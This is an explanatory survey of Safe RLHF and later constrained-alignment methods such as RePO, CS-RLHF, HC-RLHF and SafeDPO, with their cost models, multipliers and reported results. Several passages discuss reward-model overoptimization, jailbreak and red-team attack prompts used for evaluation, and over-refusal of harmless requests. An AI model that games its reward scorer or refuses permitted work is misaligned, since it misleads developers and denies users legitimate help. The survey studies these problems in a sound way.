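# The influence of Safe RLHF on constrained and multi-objective preference alignment

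## How Safe RLHF works and what its authors measured

Safe RLHF trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a separately learned measure of harm below a limit. Dai, Pan and six colleagues, all at Peking University, introduced the method in *Safe RLHF* in October 2023. The paper was a spotlight at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024.

Safe RLHF combines two older lines of work, safe reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that must maximize reward while keeping a cost within a set limit. RLHF is the standard way to fit a language model to human preferences.

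### From human comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have trained to follow instructions. People then read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The developers use many of these preference pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. For each pair, training minimizes

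loss = −log σ(R(better) − R(worse))

where R is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A pair that the model ranks correctly by two points adds 0.13 to the loss. The same pair ranked the wrong way round adds 2.13.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely, in small steps. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model made when preference training began.

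The word "better" is ambiguous when annotators compare two responses. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help in becoming a serial killer. One response refuses, and the other sets out a plan, which is more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked. An annotator with a single vote has to decide privately how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and different annotators will weigh them differently. Anthropic had already encountered this tension in its 2022 helpful-and-harmless training.

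### Separate labels and separate scorers

In Safe RLHF, each annotator first checks a prompt and its response together against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation and self-harm. The annotator labels the pair "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. The annotator then ranks two responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the serial-killer example, the plan ranks higher for helpfulness, the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, and only the refusal is labeled safe.

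This scheme came from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset paper that the same group released in July of that year. The group first asked annotators to label and rank in one pass, but annotators and researchers disagreed so often about what a harmless answer to a harmful question looks like that much of the ranking data was unusable. Splitting the job into two stages raised agreement in their quality checks by about 15%. Models trained on the data inherit the idea of harm held by its 70 or so annotators. Ji and colleagues conceded that these annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which could narrow the range of preferences in the data.

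The helpfulness rankings train a reward model with the loss given above. Only differences between scores enter that loss, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of zero has no particular meaning. That is fine for ranking but useless for setting a limit. Harm therefore gets its own scorer, the cost model, with two extra terms in its loss:

loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ · C(less harmful))

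Here C is the cost, and s₁ and s₂ are the safety labels of the two responses, with +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The first term ranks the responses, as before. The other two terms shrink when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs, which fixes the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero. Dai and colleagues describe this as comparing every response with an imaginary one exactly on that boundary.

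The extra terms made the model much more accurate at classifying safety. A harm scorer trained on rankings alone ordered 69.5% of test pairs correctly but matched the safety labels only 55.4% of the time, not much better than chance. With the labels in the loss, the first-round cost model reached 74.5% on ordering and 95.6% on safety labels.

### The constraint and its multiplier

The authors wanted a per-response constraint: maximize the average reward, subject to a cost of zero or less for every response the model might give to any prompt. Reinforcement learning works from averages over sampled responses, however, and Dai and colleagues judged that a guarantee over all possible responses would be hard to enforce that way. They substituted an expected-cost constraint:

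average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses the number d beforehand, and the average cost must stay at or below −d. Because the limit applies to the average, a model can meet it while still giving a few harmful responses, provided that many others are very safe. Later work tried to fix this weakness.

To train under this constraint the authors use a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which is the weight on harm. The model's parameters change so as to minimize

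−(average reward) + λ · (average cost + d)

while λ, which can never be negative, moves in the direction that makes the same expression larger. In practice the two updates alternate. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model and cost model score the answers. PPO then adjusts the language model, with a share 1/(1 + λ) of the weight on helpfulness and λ/(1 + λ) on harm. At λ = 1 the split is even; at λ = 4 harm has four fifths of the weight. The team also keeps a running average of recent costs and uses it to update the multiplier:

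ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · (average cost + d)

where α is a learning rate. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive.

In the third training round, λ starts at 1, α is 0.04 and the limit on average cost is −3, so d = 3. If the average cost is −1, the typical response is on the safe side of zero, but the average still exceeds the limit by 2. The logarithm of λ then rises by 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, and λ goes from 1 to about 1.08. If the average cost were −5 instead, it would be 2 below the limit, and λ would fall to about 0.92. One update changes little, but the penalty keeps growing as long as the model exceeds the limit and shrinks while it stays within it, which leaves more room to improve helpfulness.

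### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure for three rounds, starting from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions and has little safety training. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. The rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model by hand and added the successful prompts to the training set.

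| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Prompts from the team's own attacks | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Response pairs with both responses unsafe | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The last row shows that the cost model became less accurate as the language model got safer and the prompts got trickier. By the third round, it misjudged whether a response was safe about one time in seven. The constraint limits the cost model's score, so it limits harm only as well as that score measures it.

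Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the team's evaluation prompts harmful, against 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The team also had people compare the models head to head and converted the results into Elo ratings, the point system used in chess. Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps correspond to winning roughly 89% and 80% of comparisons.

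GPT-4, acting as a second judge, gave gains of 245 and 268 points. Dai and colleagues call the two sets of ratings almost consistent, which is a bit generous. Both judges reported large gains, but they differ by 119 points on helpfulness and disagree about which quality improved more.

The 2.45% also depends on what counts as harmful. One of the attack prompts asked for the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2 listed some, which Dai and colleagues count as a successful attack, and Beaver-v3 declined. Someone preparing for a debate might well prefer Beaver-v2's response. Dai and colleagues report no separate test of over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so their figures don't show how much of the safety gain came with more over-refusal. All of the conversations were a single turn long.

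Safe RLHF cost about $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for training equipment. Each round took about three weeks of labeling and checking, followed by 10 to 20 hours of training.

### How much the separate labels and the moving weight contributed

Comparing Beaver-v3 with Alpaca-7B can't show which change caused the improvement, because Beaver-v3 was trained over three rounds with new data and a set of hand-made attacks. Two narrower experiments come closer to isolating a cause.

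In the first experiment, the team asked annotators for a single overall preference between the round-one responses, instead of separate rankings for helpfulness and safety. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for separate helpfulness judgments and 66.53% for separate safety judgments. Researchers checking the labels approved less than 80% of the single-preference labels, compared with 90% or more of the separate ones. Ordinary PPO training on the single preferences made the model clearly more helpful, but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Asking separate questions raised agreement only modestly, and annotators still disagreed on about a third of the comparisons.

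Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, later ran a similar comparison on three generations of Alpaca-style models. Models trained with separate labels beat their untuned starting points on harmlessness in 86.5%, 94.0% and 92.5% of comparisons. With single labels, the figures were 86.1%, 88.6% and 86.8%. The advantage of separate labels was between five and six points for the two newer models and less than half a point for the oldest. However, the single-label models were trained with ordinary RLHF and the others with Safe RLHF, so the labels and the algorithm changed together.

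The second experiment compared Safe RLHF's λ, which changes during training, with reward shaping, in which the developer subtracts the cost from the reward using a weight ν fixed before training (R − ν · C). Dai and colleagues tried seven values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but Safe RLHF still had higher win rates against Alpaca-7B. Dai and colleagues note in the 2023 preprint that GPT-4 was the only judge for these win rates.

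This result supports only a narrow conclusion. If λ settles at some value during training, Safe RLHF from then on optimizes essentially the same thing as reward shaping with ν set to that value, because the constant d doesn't affect the direction in which the model's parameters move. In principle, someone who knew the right fixed weight in advance should end up in about the same place. The experiment covers seven weights, with a wide gap between 2 and 5, and it can't rule out a better one in that gap. Safe RLHF's more secure advantage is practical, since a developer can state a limit on a scale where zero has a meaning and let one training run find the weight, instead of doing seven runs and picking among them.

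An adaptive weight does not guarantee a good balance either. In the July 2023 BeaverTails paper, Ji and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive weights on Alpaca-7B, using their own scorers. The untuned model had an average reward of −17.50 and an average cost of 1.04. Reward shaping with a fixed weight of 1 improved both, to −8.44 and −0.80. The version with an adaptive λ was by far the safest of the three but also the least helpful, with a cost of −10.25 and a reward of −24.93. The October experiments avoided that outcome, but they used different data, more rounds and different settings, and nobody has isolated which of these made the difference.

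### Whether it was the first

Dai and colleagues call Safe RLHF the first integration of safe reinforcement learning and RLHF. They qualify this with "to the best of our knowledge" in the introduction but not in the conclusion. The claim is incorrect if it refers to the October 2023 paper.

BeaverTails had most of the method three months earlier: separate rankings, a cost model whose loss includes the safety labels, and PPO with an adaptive Lagrange multiplier. Seven of its nine authors, including Wang, later co-wrote Safe RLHF. BeaverTails credits the method to PKU-Beaver, a code release from earlier in 2023 by six of the same people, again including Wang. The October paper is better seen as the full account of a method the group had already built and partly published. It added the repeated rounds, the human evaluation and the wider comparison with fixed weights.

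Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) submitted the preprint of *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* on 6 October 2023, shortly before the Safe RLHF preprint appeared. They also added constraints to RLHF and solved the problem with Lagrange multipliers, but their aim was to prevent overoptimization, in which raising a reward model's score past a certain point makes the responses worse. They combined several reward models, each scoring a different aspect of quality, with no special role for harm. The multipliers set the weights so that each score stayed in the range where it was reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method as keeping the model as close as possible to its starting point while the reward models hit their targets.

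Counting its code and BeaverTails, the Peking University group can reasonably be described as early, and possibly first, in using a constrained method to limit a learned measure of harm. The broader idea of constrained RLHF has at least two origins.

### The data and scorers as shared equipment

Dai and colleagues published their training code and the preference data from all three rounds, and the team has also released the Beaver chat models with their reward and cost models. In June 2024, an overlapping team that did not include Wang released the much larger PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 prompt-response pairs with safety labels, and 166,800 preference comparisons. It expands the 14 harm categories to 19 and grades harm at three levels of severity. These releases give a university lab without $70,000 to spend on annotators much of what it needs to study constrained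 alignment.

Sharing a dataset and scoring models makes results easier to compare, but it can make evaluation circular. If a later team trains a model on PKU-SafeRLHF and uses the Beaver reward and cost models to steer the training, it may then report Beaver scores as its results. Better scores would show that the new method is good at optimizing for those two models, but not that people would find the responses more helpful or less harmful. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the general problem, in which optimizing a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's own score, while quality as humans judge it improves for a while and then often declines.

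Dai and colleagues knew of this risk and tried to avoid it by choosing training checkpoints with a small human evaluation and a "unified" pair of scorers trained on data from all three rounds. Those scorers ranked 74% of test pairs correctly for helpfulness and 70% for harmlessness. The team therefore relied partly on its own scorers to choose the models, although people and GPT-4 made the final comparisons.

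There is some evidence that the scale is informative outside the lab that built it. In the PKU-SafeRLHF paper, Ji and colleagues used reward and cost models trained on that dataset to rank outside models, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and found close agreement with human judges. The cost model's zero point also fell about where annotators drew the line between safe and unsafe. This supports using the scores to compare models that never trained against these scorers. It is much weaker support for using them on models that did, because such training reinforces whatever the scorer overrates. An improvement in Beaver reward or cost shows progress only on the original team's own scale unless human judges or an unrelated scorer confirm it.

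## Replacing the average-cost constraint

The main technical objection to Safe RLHF is that its constraint on average cost lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" and illustrate it with responses to two prompts, one with a cost of −10 and the other with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second response is still unsafe for whoever receives it.

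Under a stricter limit, a response with a very low cost can still offset a harmful one. The example would fail the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds, but costs of −11 and 5, which average −3, would pass.

The average is also a poor training signal. Lowering a cost from −10 to −11 reduces the average as much as lowering one from 5 to 4, though only the second change brings an unsafe response closer to safety. And once the average is under the limit, λ falls, which weakens the penalty on the remaining unsafe responses. Peng and colleagues tested this on a model whose average cost was already below zero while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. More training under the average constraint did not make it safer, but penalizing only the positive costs reduced the number of unsafe responses.

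### RePO: counting only unsafe responses

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a safe response counts as zero however safe it is. The costs in the example become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5. Training then maximizes

average reward − λ · average of max(C, 0)

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The average of max(C, 0) is zero only if every response has a cost of zero or less. Driving it to zero therefore amounts to the per-response constraint that Dai and colleagues had set aside.

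In each training step, RePO uses the cost model to sort a batch of responses into safe and unsafe ones. PPO optimizes only for helpfulness on the safe responses. On the unsafe ones, it uses λ to split the weight between helpfulness and harm, as Safe RLHF does. λ then rises in proportion to the average positive cost in the batch. That average is never negative, so λ can never fall, and Peng and colleagues cap it to prevent runaway growth. A high λ should reduce helpfulness less than it does in Safe RLHF, because it applies only to unsafe responses.

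Peng and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS 2025. The results below are from the February 2025 revision of their preprint.

| Starting model | Further training | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe, by Beaver cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
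| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF's result on Alpaca-7B is an example of offsetting, with an average cost far below zero even though more than 9% of the responses are unsafe. RePO cuts that share to about 4%. It can't reduce it to zero because a language model gives every possible response at least a tiny probability, so the per-response constraint is a target that RePO doesn't guarantee.

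RePO was trained with the same Beaver reward and cost models that produced the Beaver scores in the table, so GPT-4's evaluations are better evidence. RePO's lead is even wider in those evaluations. However, GPT-4 judged responses to a different set of prompts, which combined other researchers' safety datasets with 100 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Safe RLHF's drop from 90.58% to 51.16% therefore reflects a change in both the prompts and the judge.

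Peng and colleagues say that the comparison with Safe RLHF isolates the effect of counting only positive costs. This claim is more convincing for Llama 3.2-3B, where they trained both versions themselves, than for Alpaca-7B, where they used a model that the Safe RLHF team had released. Even on Llama, RePO ended with a much lower average cost, so Safe RLHF with a stricter limit might have closed some of the gap.

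### CS-RLHF: a fixed penalty and a different cost model

Certifiable Safe-RLHF (CS-RLHF) also discards negative values, but it does so after averaging instead of before. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximize

average reward − λ · max(average cost − limit, 0)

with a λ that stays fixed throughout training. With a limit of zero, the example's average of −2.5 gives a penalty of 0, compared with 2.5 under RePO, and the unsafe response goes unpunished. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge in the June 2026 version that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". They argue that a constraint on every response would make training brittle, because the worst cases would dominate it.

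The fixed penalty removes the need to keep adjusting λ. A theorem shows that, if rewards are bounded, a large enough λ makes any sizable excess cost outweigh everything the model could gain in helpfulness. The best possible model under the penalty then exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen margin, and halving that margin requires doubling λ. The theorem covers only this ideal model, and PPO may find a worse one. In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by trying several values rather than calculating the one the theorem requires. Developers must therefore still choose a weight by trial, as in reward shaping, although this penalty switches off once the average cost is within the limit.

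The new cost model may reduce offsetting more than the penalty does. It scores each response between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe), which limits how much one harmless response can lower the average. As a rough illustration, the logistic function turns costs of −10 and 5 into about 0.00 and 0.99. Their average is about 0.50, so the pair would violate any lower limit. Offsetting is still possible, but it takes more safe responses. With a limit of 0.1, one response at 0.9 needs eight at zero to balance it.

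Pandit and colleagues had a different reason for changing the cost model. Safe RLHF's version learns partly from rankings, so ranking two harmless responses still trains it to give one of them a higher cost. The number of possible comparisons also grows faster than the number of safety labels. Five responses to a prompt have five labels but ten pairs, and in a constructed example of that size, the rankings cause the model to score a safe response as unsafe. CS-RLHF drops rankings and trains a classifier on 2,500 prompt-response pairs that people labeled safe or unsafe. Any information that could help someone do harm counts as unsafe, whatever the user's intent.

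The authors report that Safe RLHF's cost model overreacts to alarming words. In one example, a writer asks how a character could pick a lock, and the cost model classes the response as unsafe even though it says to call a locksmith. On 1,000 prompts, the cost model classed only 94 of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, while human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. This is hard to reconcile with RePO's evaluation, in which a Beaver cost model classed 90.58% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. The two evaluations used different prompts, but the gap is so large that the teams may also have set up or interpreted the scores differently.

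On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22. CS-RLHF's own cost model judged the responses, so this comparison is circular too. Human judges compared the two methods on 1,172 prompts and found a smaller difference, with CS-RLHF winning about 59% of the time on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting ties as half. The abstract rounds both up to "approximately 60%". CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the human comparison can't show which change helped.

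### HC-RLHF: a limit that holds with a stated probability

A developer can measure a model's average cost only on a sample of responses, so a model that looks safe on the sample can still exceed the limit overall. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which keeps the constraint on the average but requires that the chance of returning a model that breaks it be no more than δ, a number the developer chooses.

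HC-RLHF first sets some prompts aside and trains a candidate model on the rest. The candidate then answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the method computes an upper bound on the true average:

upper bound = sample average + t · s/√m

Here m is the number of held-out responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution and grows as δ shrinks. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on the original model or collect more data.

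For example, suppose the limit is zero, δ = 0.1, the sample average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 4. With 100 held-out responses, the bound is −0.5 + 1.29 × 4/10, or about 0.02, so the candidate fails. With 400 responses and the same average and standard deviation, the bound is about −0.24, so the candidate passes.

HC-RLHF trains the candidate under a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, so that the candidate is more likely to pass. The extra margin is needed because training repeatedly checks the same data, which makes the candidate look safer than it is.

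None of this stops very safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones. If a model gave 1,000 held-out responses, half with a cost of −10 and half with a cost of 5, the upper bound on the average cost would be about −2.2, and the model would pass easily even though half of its responses were unsafe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 follow-up from the same laboratory that addresses this weakness by constraining the distribution of costs instead of the average alone.

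The guarantee also assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts resemble the held-out ones. Chittepu and colleagues note that new attacks or changes in how people phrase requests could weaken the guarantee.

The cost model is a more serious problem. Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs on rankings alone, without the safety-label terms that make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses in Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF can therefore guarantee that the average cost stays below zero without establishing that the responses are safe.

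In the main test of the guarantee, the team ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1, and it never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result fits the theory. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test can reject an unsafe model. In a second experiment, on Llama 3.2-3B, the team tried five limits from 0 to −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

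GPT-4 also compared the two methods' Llama models on 100 prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF model more helpful on 55 prompts and the Safe RLHF model more helpful on 30, with ties on the rest. For harmlessness, it favored HC-RLHF on 46 and Safe RLHF on 29, again with ties on the rest. The pessimistic constraint evidently didn't make the model less helpful by GPT-4's ratings, though 100 prompts is a small sample.

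### Why the model and λ can chase each other

Safe RLHF alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, so each lags behind changes in the other. By the time the model is safe enough, λ may be too high, and the model keeps becoming more cautious than necessary. λ then falls, possibly so far that the model breaks the limit again.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a simple problem to show that such cycles need not die out. Suppose that one update changes x to increase the product x · y, while another changes y to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, each simultaneous update moves the pair about 0.5% farther from the solution, so it spirals outward and is 64% farther away after 100 updates. The average of all the positions can still converge, but this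 does little to help a developer who releases the last model rather than an average of all the models produced during training.

Their remedy is to update on a forecast. If g is the latest signal for changing λ, the optimistic method uses

2 · g(now) − g(previous)

If the average cost was 2 above the limit at the last step and is 1 above it now, the corrected signal is 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. The violation is already shrinking, so λ stops rising before it overshoots.

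Li and colleagues prove that if training can assign any probabilities to the responses, the latest model converges to the best one that satisfies the constraints, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor at each step. For a neural network, which is less flexible, they prove convergence only to a neighborhood of the best solution, whose size depends on the errors in each update. Both results assume that rewards are bounded, that the reference model gives every allowed response a nonzero probability, and that some model satisfies every constraint by a positive margin. The neural-network result also requires the response probabilities to change smoothly with the network's parameters.

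The theorem covers average constraints, so even a model that converges perfectly can offset unsafe responses with safe ones. It also doesn't obviously apply to RePO. Peng and colleagues point out that strict constraints may well leave no slack, which is one reason they replaced the ordinary multiplier with a penalty that only grows.

The work is mainly theoretical. Its one language-model experiment trained Alpaca-7B with the Beaver scorers, and the optimistic version achieved higher reward and better safety scores than ordinary updates. Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable. The step size for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in the original Safe RLHF runs. They also applied the forecast only to λ and trained the model with standard PPO, while the theory uses forecasts for both. The experiment shows that the forecast makes training with large steps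 more stable, but it gives little reason to think that the original runs were unstable.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found instability when they extended Safe RLHF to models that take both images and text. In *Safe RLHF-V*, they report that the ordinary λ updates could make a model collapse. They capped λ, and the resulting method improved both helpfulness and safety in three 7-billion-parameter vision-language models, as judged by GPT-4o.

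### Constraints during training and at generation time

Even if training converges, the model may exceed the limit along the way, which matters if people see its responses during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced SafeX-RLHF, which requires every model used in training to satisfy the average constraints. The contribution is mainly theoretical, and the language-model test adjusted only eight parameters of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In that test, SafeX-RLHF stayed within the limit throughout but finished less helpful than a multiplier-based method that repeatedly exceeded the limit.

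Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), described in a July 2026 paper by Chittepu and colleagues, applies the constraint when the language model generates text and leaves the model itself unchanged. LARA uses a small set of prompts to find a suitable λ. In its simplest form, it then generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. The team tested LARA on 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, and in the Llama results Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

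## Safety-aware preference optimization without reinforcement learning

Most of the methods above change Safe RLHF's constraint but still train with reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of memory and computation. During PPO, Safe RLHF keeps six networks in memory: the language model, the reference model, the reward and cost models, and two more that predict future reward and cost. The language model must also generate new responses throughout training. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2024) called this approach computationally demanding and unstable and, like several other teams, turned to direct preference optimization (DPO).

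### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They start from the usual RLHF goal, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the drift from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution. The best model gives each response a probability proportional to

P_ref(response) · exp(R(response)/β)

where P_ref is the probability under the reference model and R is the reward. The formula also works in reverse, so that a model's probabilities reveal the reward for which it is the best model:

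R(response) = β · ln(P(response)/P_ref(response)) + a constant for each prompt

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Substituting this expression into the reward model's loss gives

loss = −log σ(m), with m = β · [ln(P(better)/P_ref(better)) − ln(P(worse)/P_ref(worse))]

The language model can now learn directly from preference pairs. At the start, it is identical to the reference model, so m = 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the better response and halving that of the worse one raises m to 0.14 and lowers the loss to 0.63. Each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−m), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as m grows.

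DPO needs only the language model and the reference model, and it generates no text during training. But its only safety signal comes from the preference pairs. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with ordinary DPO, the average reward rose from 1.78 to 6.16, but the average cost also rose, from 10.63 to 12.45.

### Three ways to keep the average-cost constraint

Liu and colleagues proposed Constrained DPO (C-DPO), which alternates DPO with updates of λ. For a given λ, it scores the responses in the dataset by R − λ · C, relabels the pairs by those scores and runs DPO on them. It then updates λ from the resulting model's average cost, as Safe RLHF does. C-DPO removes PPO but still requires the reward and cost models, and each new λ requires another training run.

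With a cost limit of zero and λ = 0.4, C-DPO reached an average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58, compared with 0.39 and −11.64 for Beaver-v1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Beaver-v1, which started from a different model and was far safer than the limit required. C-DPO with λ = 1 is a closer match, with a reward of 2.90 and a cost of −9.47. Safe responses can also still offset unsafe ones in the average cost. At λ = 0.4, the reported spread of costs around the average was 16.70, so a large share of the responses were probably unsafe.

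*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) introduces SACPO, which aligns the model for one objective and then for the other. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the best model for helpfulness and safety together is the best model for helpfulness, reweighted for safety. SACPO therefore runs DPO on helpfulness pairs, takes the result as the new reference model, and runs DPO again on harmlessness pairs with β/λ in place of β. It needs no separate scorers, and the two steps can use different datasets.

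SACPO does not update λ during training, because Wachi and colleagues considered evaluations of a language model too noisy to guide the updates. Instead, they tried several values of β/λ. They also trained one deliberately cautious model and averaged its weights with those of the helpful model, which gives intermediate balances between helpfulness and safety without further training. With GPT-4 as judge, three settings beat Beaver-v1 on both helpfulness and safety. In theory, the order of the helpfulness and safety steps makes no difference, but starting with safety gave worse results, similar to Safe RLHF's. The two orders also used different values of β, so the order may not be the only cause.

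*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) computes λ before training. The best model for any λ has a known formula, so the method can estimate the right λ from the reference model's responses and then train once on pairs relabeled with that weight. One version uses reward and cost models, and the other uses additional language models in their place.

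In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) later ran the official code for both versions with seven values of λ in total. They measured helpfulness on a scale where their supervised baseline scores 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness scores 10. The safest model gave safe responses 90.63% of the time but scored only 0.61 for helpfulness. The most helpful model scored 6.51, and 40.13% of its responses were safe.

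Primal-dual DPO, a 2025 method, avoids separate scorers. It first trains a model on helpfulness pairs, then uses that model's probabilities to measure reward while training on harm pairs.

### SafeDPO and the per-response constraint

All these methods limit an average across responses, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. SafeDPO, which a team at LG AI Research presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, returns to the per-response constraint that Safe RLHF stated and then relaxed. RePO targets the same constraint but uses PPO.

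Kim and colleagues give every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity and leave the other rewards alone. In the formula for the best model, the exponential of minus infinity is zero, so that model never gives an unsafe response. Among safe responses, it favors the more helpful ones as usual. The changed reward also determines how to treat each pair in a dataset with helpfulness rankings and safety labels:

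- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair. Either both responses are safe and helpfulness decides, or the safe one has already won.
- If only the preferred response is unsafe, swap the two, since any safe response now beats any unsafe one.
- If both are unsafe, drop the pair, since the best model would give neither.

Ordinary DPO on the edited data then has the same loss as DPO on preferences generated by the changed reward. Unlike Safe RLHF, SafeDPO needs no harmlessness rankings.

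The proof assumes that the reference model has a minimum chance of responding safely to every prompt. The best model only reweights responses that the reference model could already produce, so without this assumption there might be no safe response to favor. Kim and colleagues consider the assumption mild because the model can always refuse. As with RePO, the result holds only for an ideal model.

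SafeDPO also adds a safety margin, Δ, for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response:

loss = −log σ(m − Δ)

In the serial-killer example, training with DPO on helpfulness preferences would make the plan more likely. SafeDPO swaps the pair, so the refusal becomes the preferred response. Before training, m = 0, so the pair's gradient weight is σ(0) = 0.5 without a margin and σ(2) = 0.88 with a margin of Δ = 2.

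The margin also keeps the weight high for longer. In this example, the weight falls to 0.5 only when m reaches 2. With β = 0.1, this happens once the ratio of the refusal's probability to the plan's has grown by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million. Modest changes in the probabilities of individual words can produce a factor this large, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words.

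The margin Δ affects how strongly training pushes toward the best model, but Kim and colleagues prove that it does not change which model is best. That model already gives unsafe responses zero probability. They used Δ = 10 in their main tests, although SafeDPO was much safer than the model it started from even without a margin. At Δ = 50 the model became less helpful. With a margin that large, the weight on mixed pairs stays near 1, and training keeps lowering the probability of unsafe responses so strongly that text quality can suffer.

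### How SafeDPO performed

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 27,000 training pairs. The fine-tuned model served as the supervised baseline and as the starting point for every method in the table except SACPO, for which they used the released model. SafeDPO trained in 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF took almost 10 hours, including the time to train its scorers.

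The last two columns come from XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the responses to these prompts.

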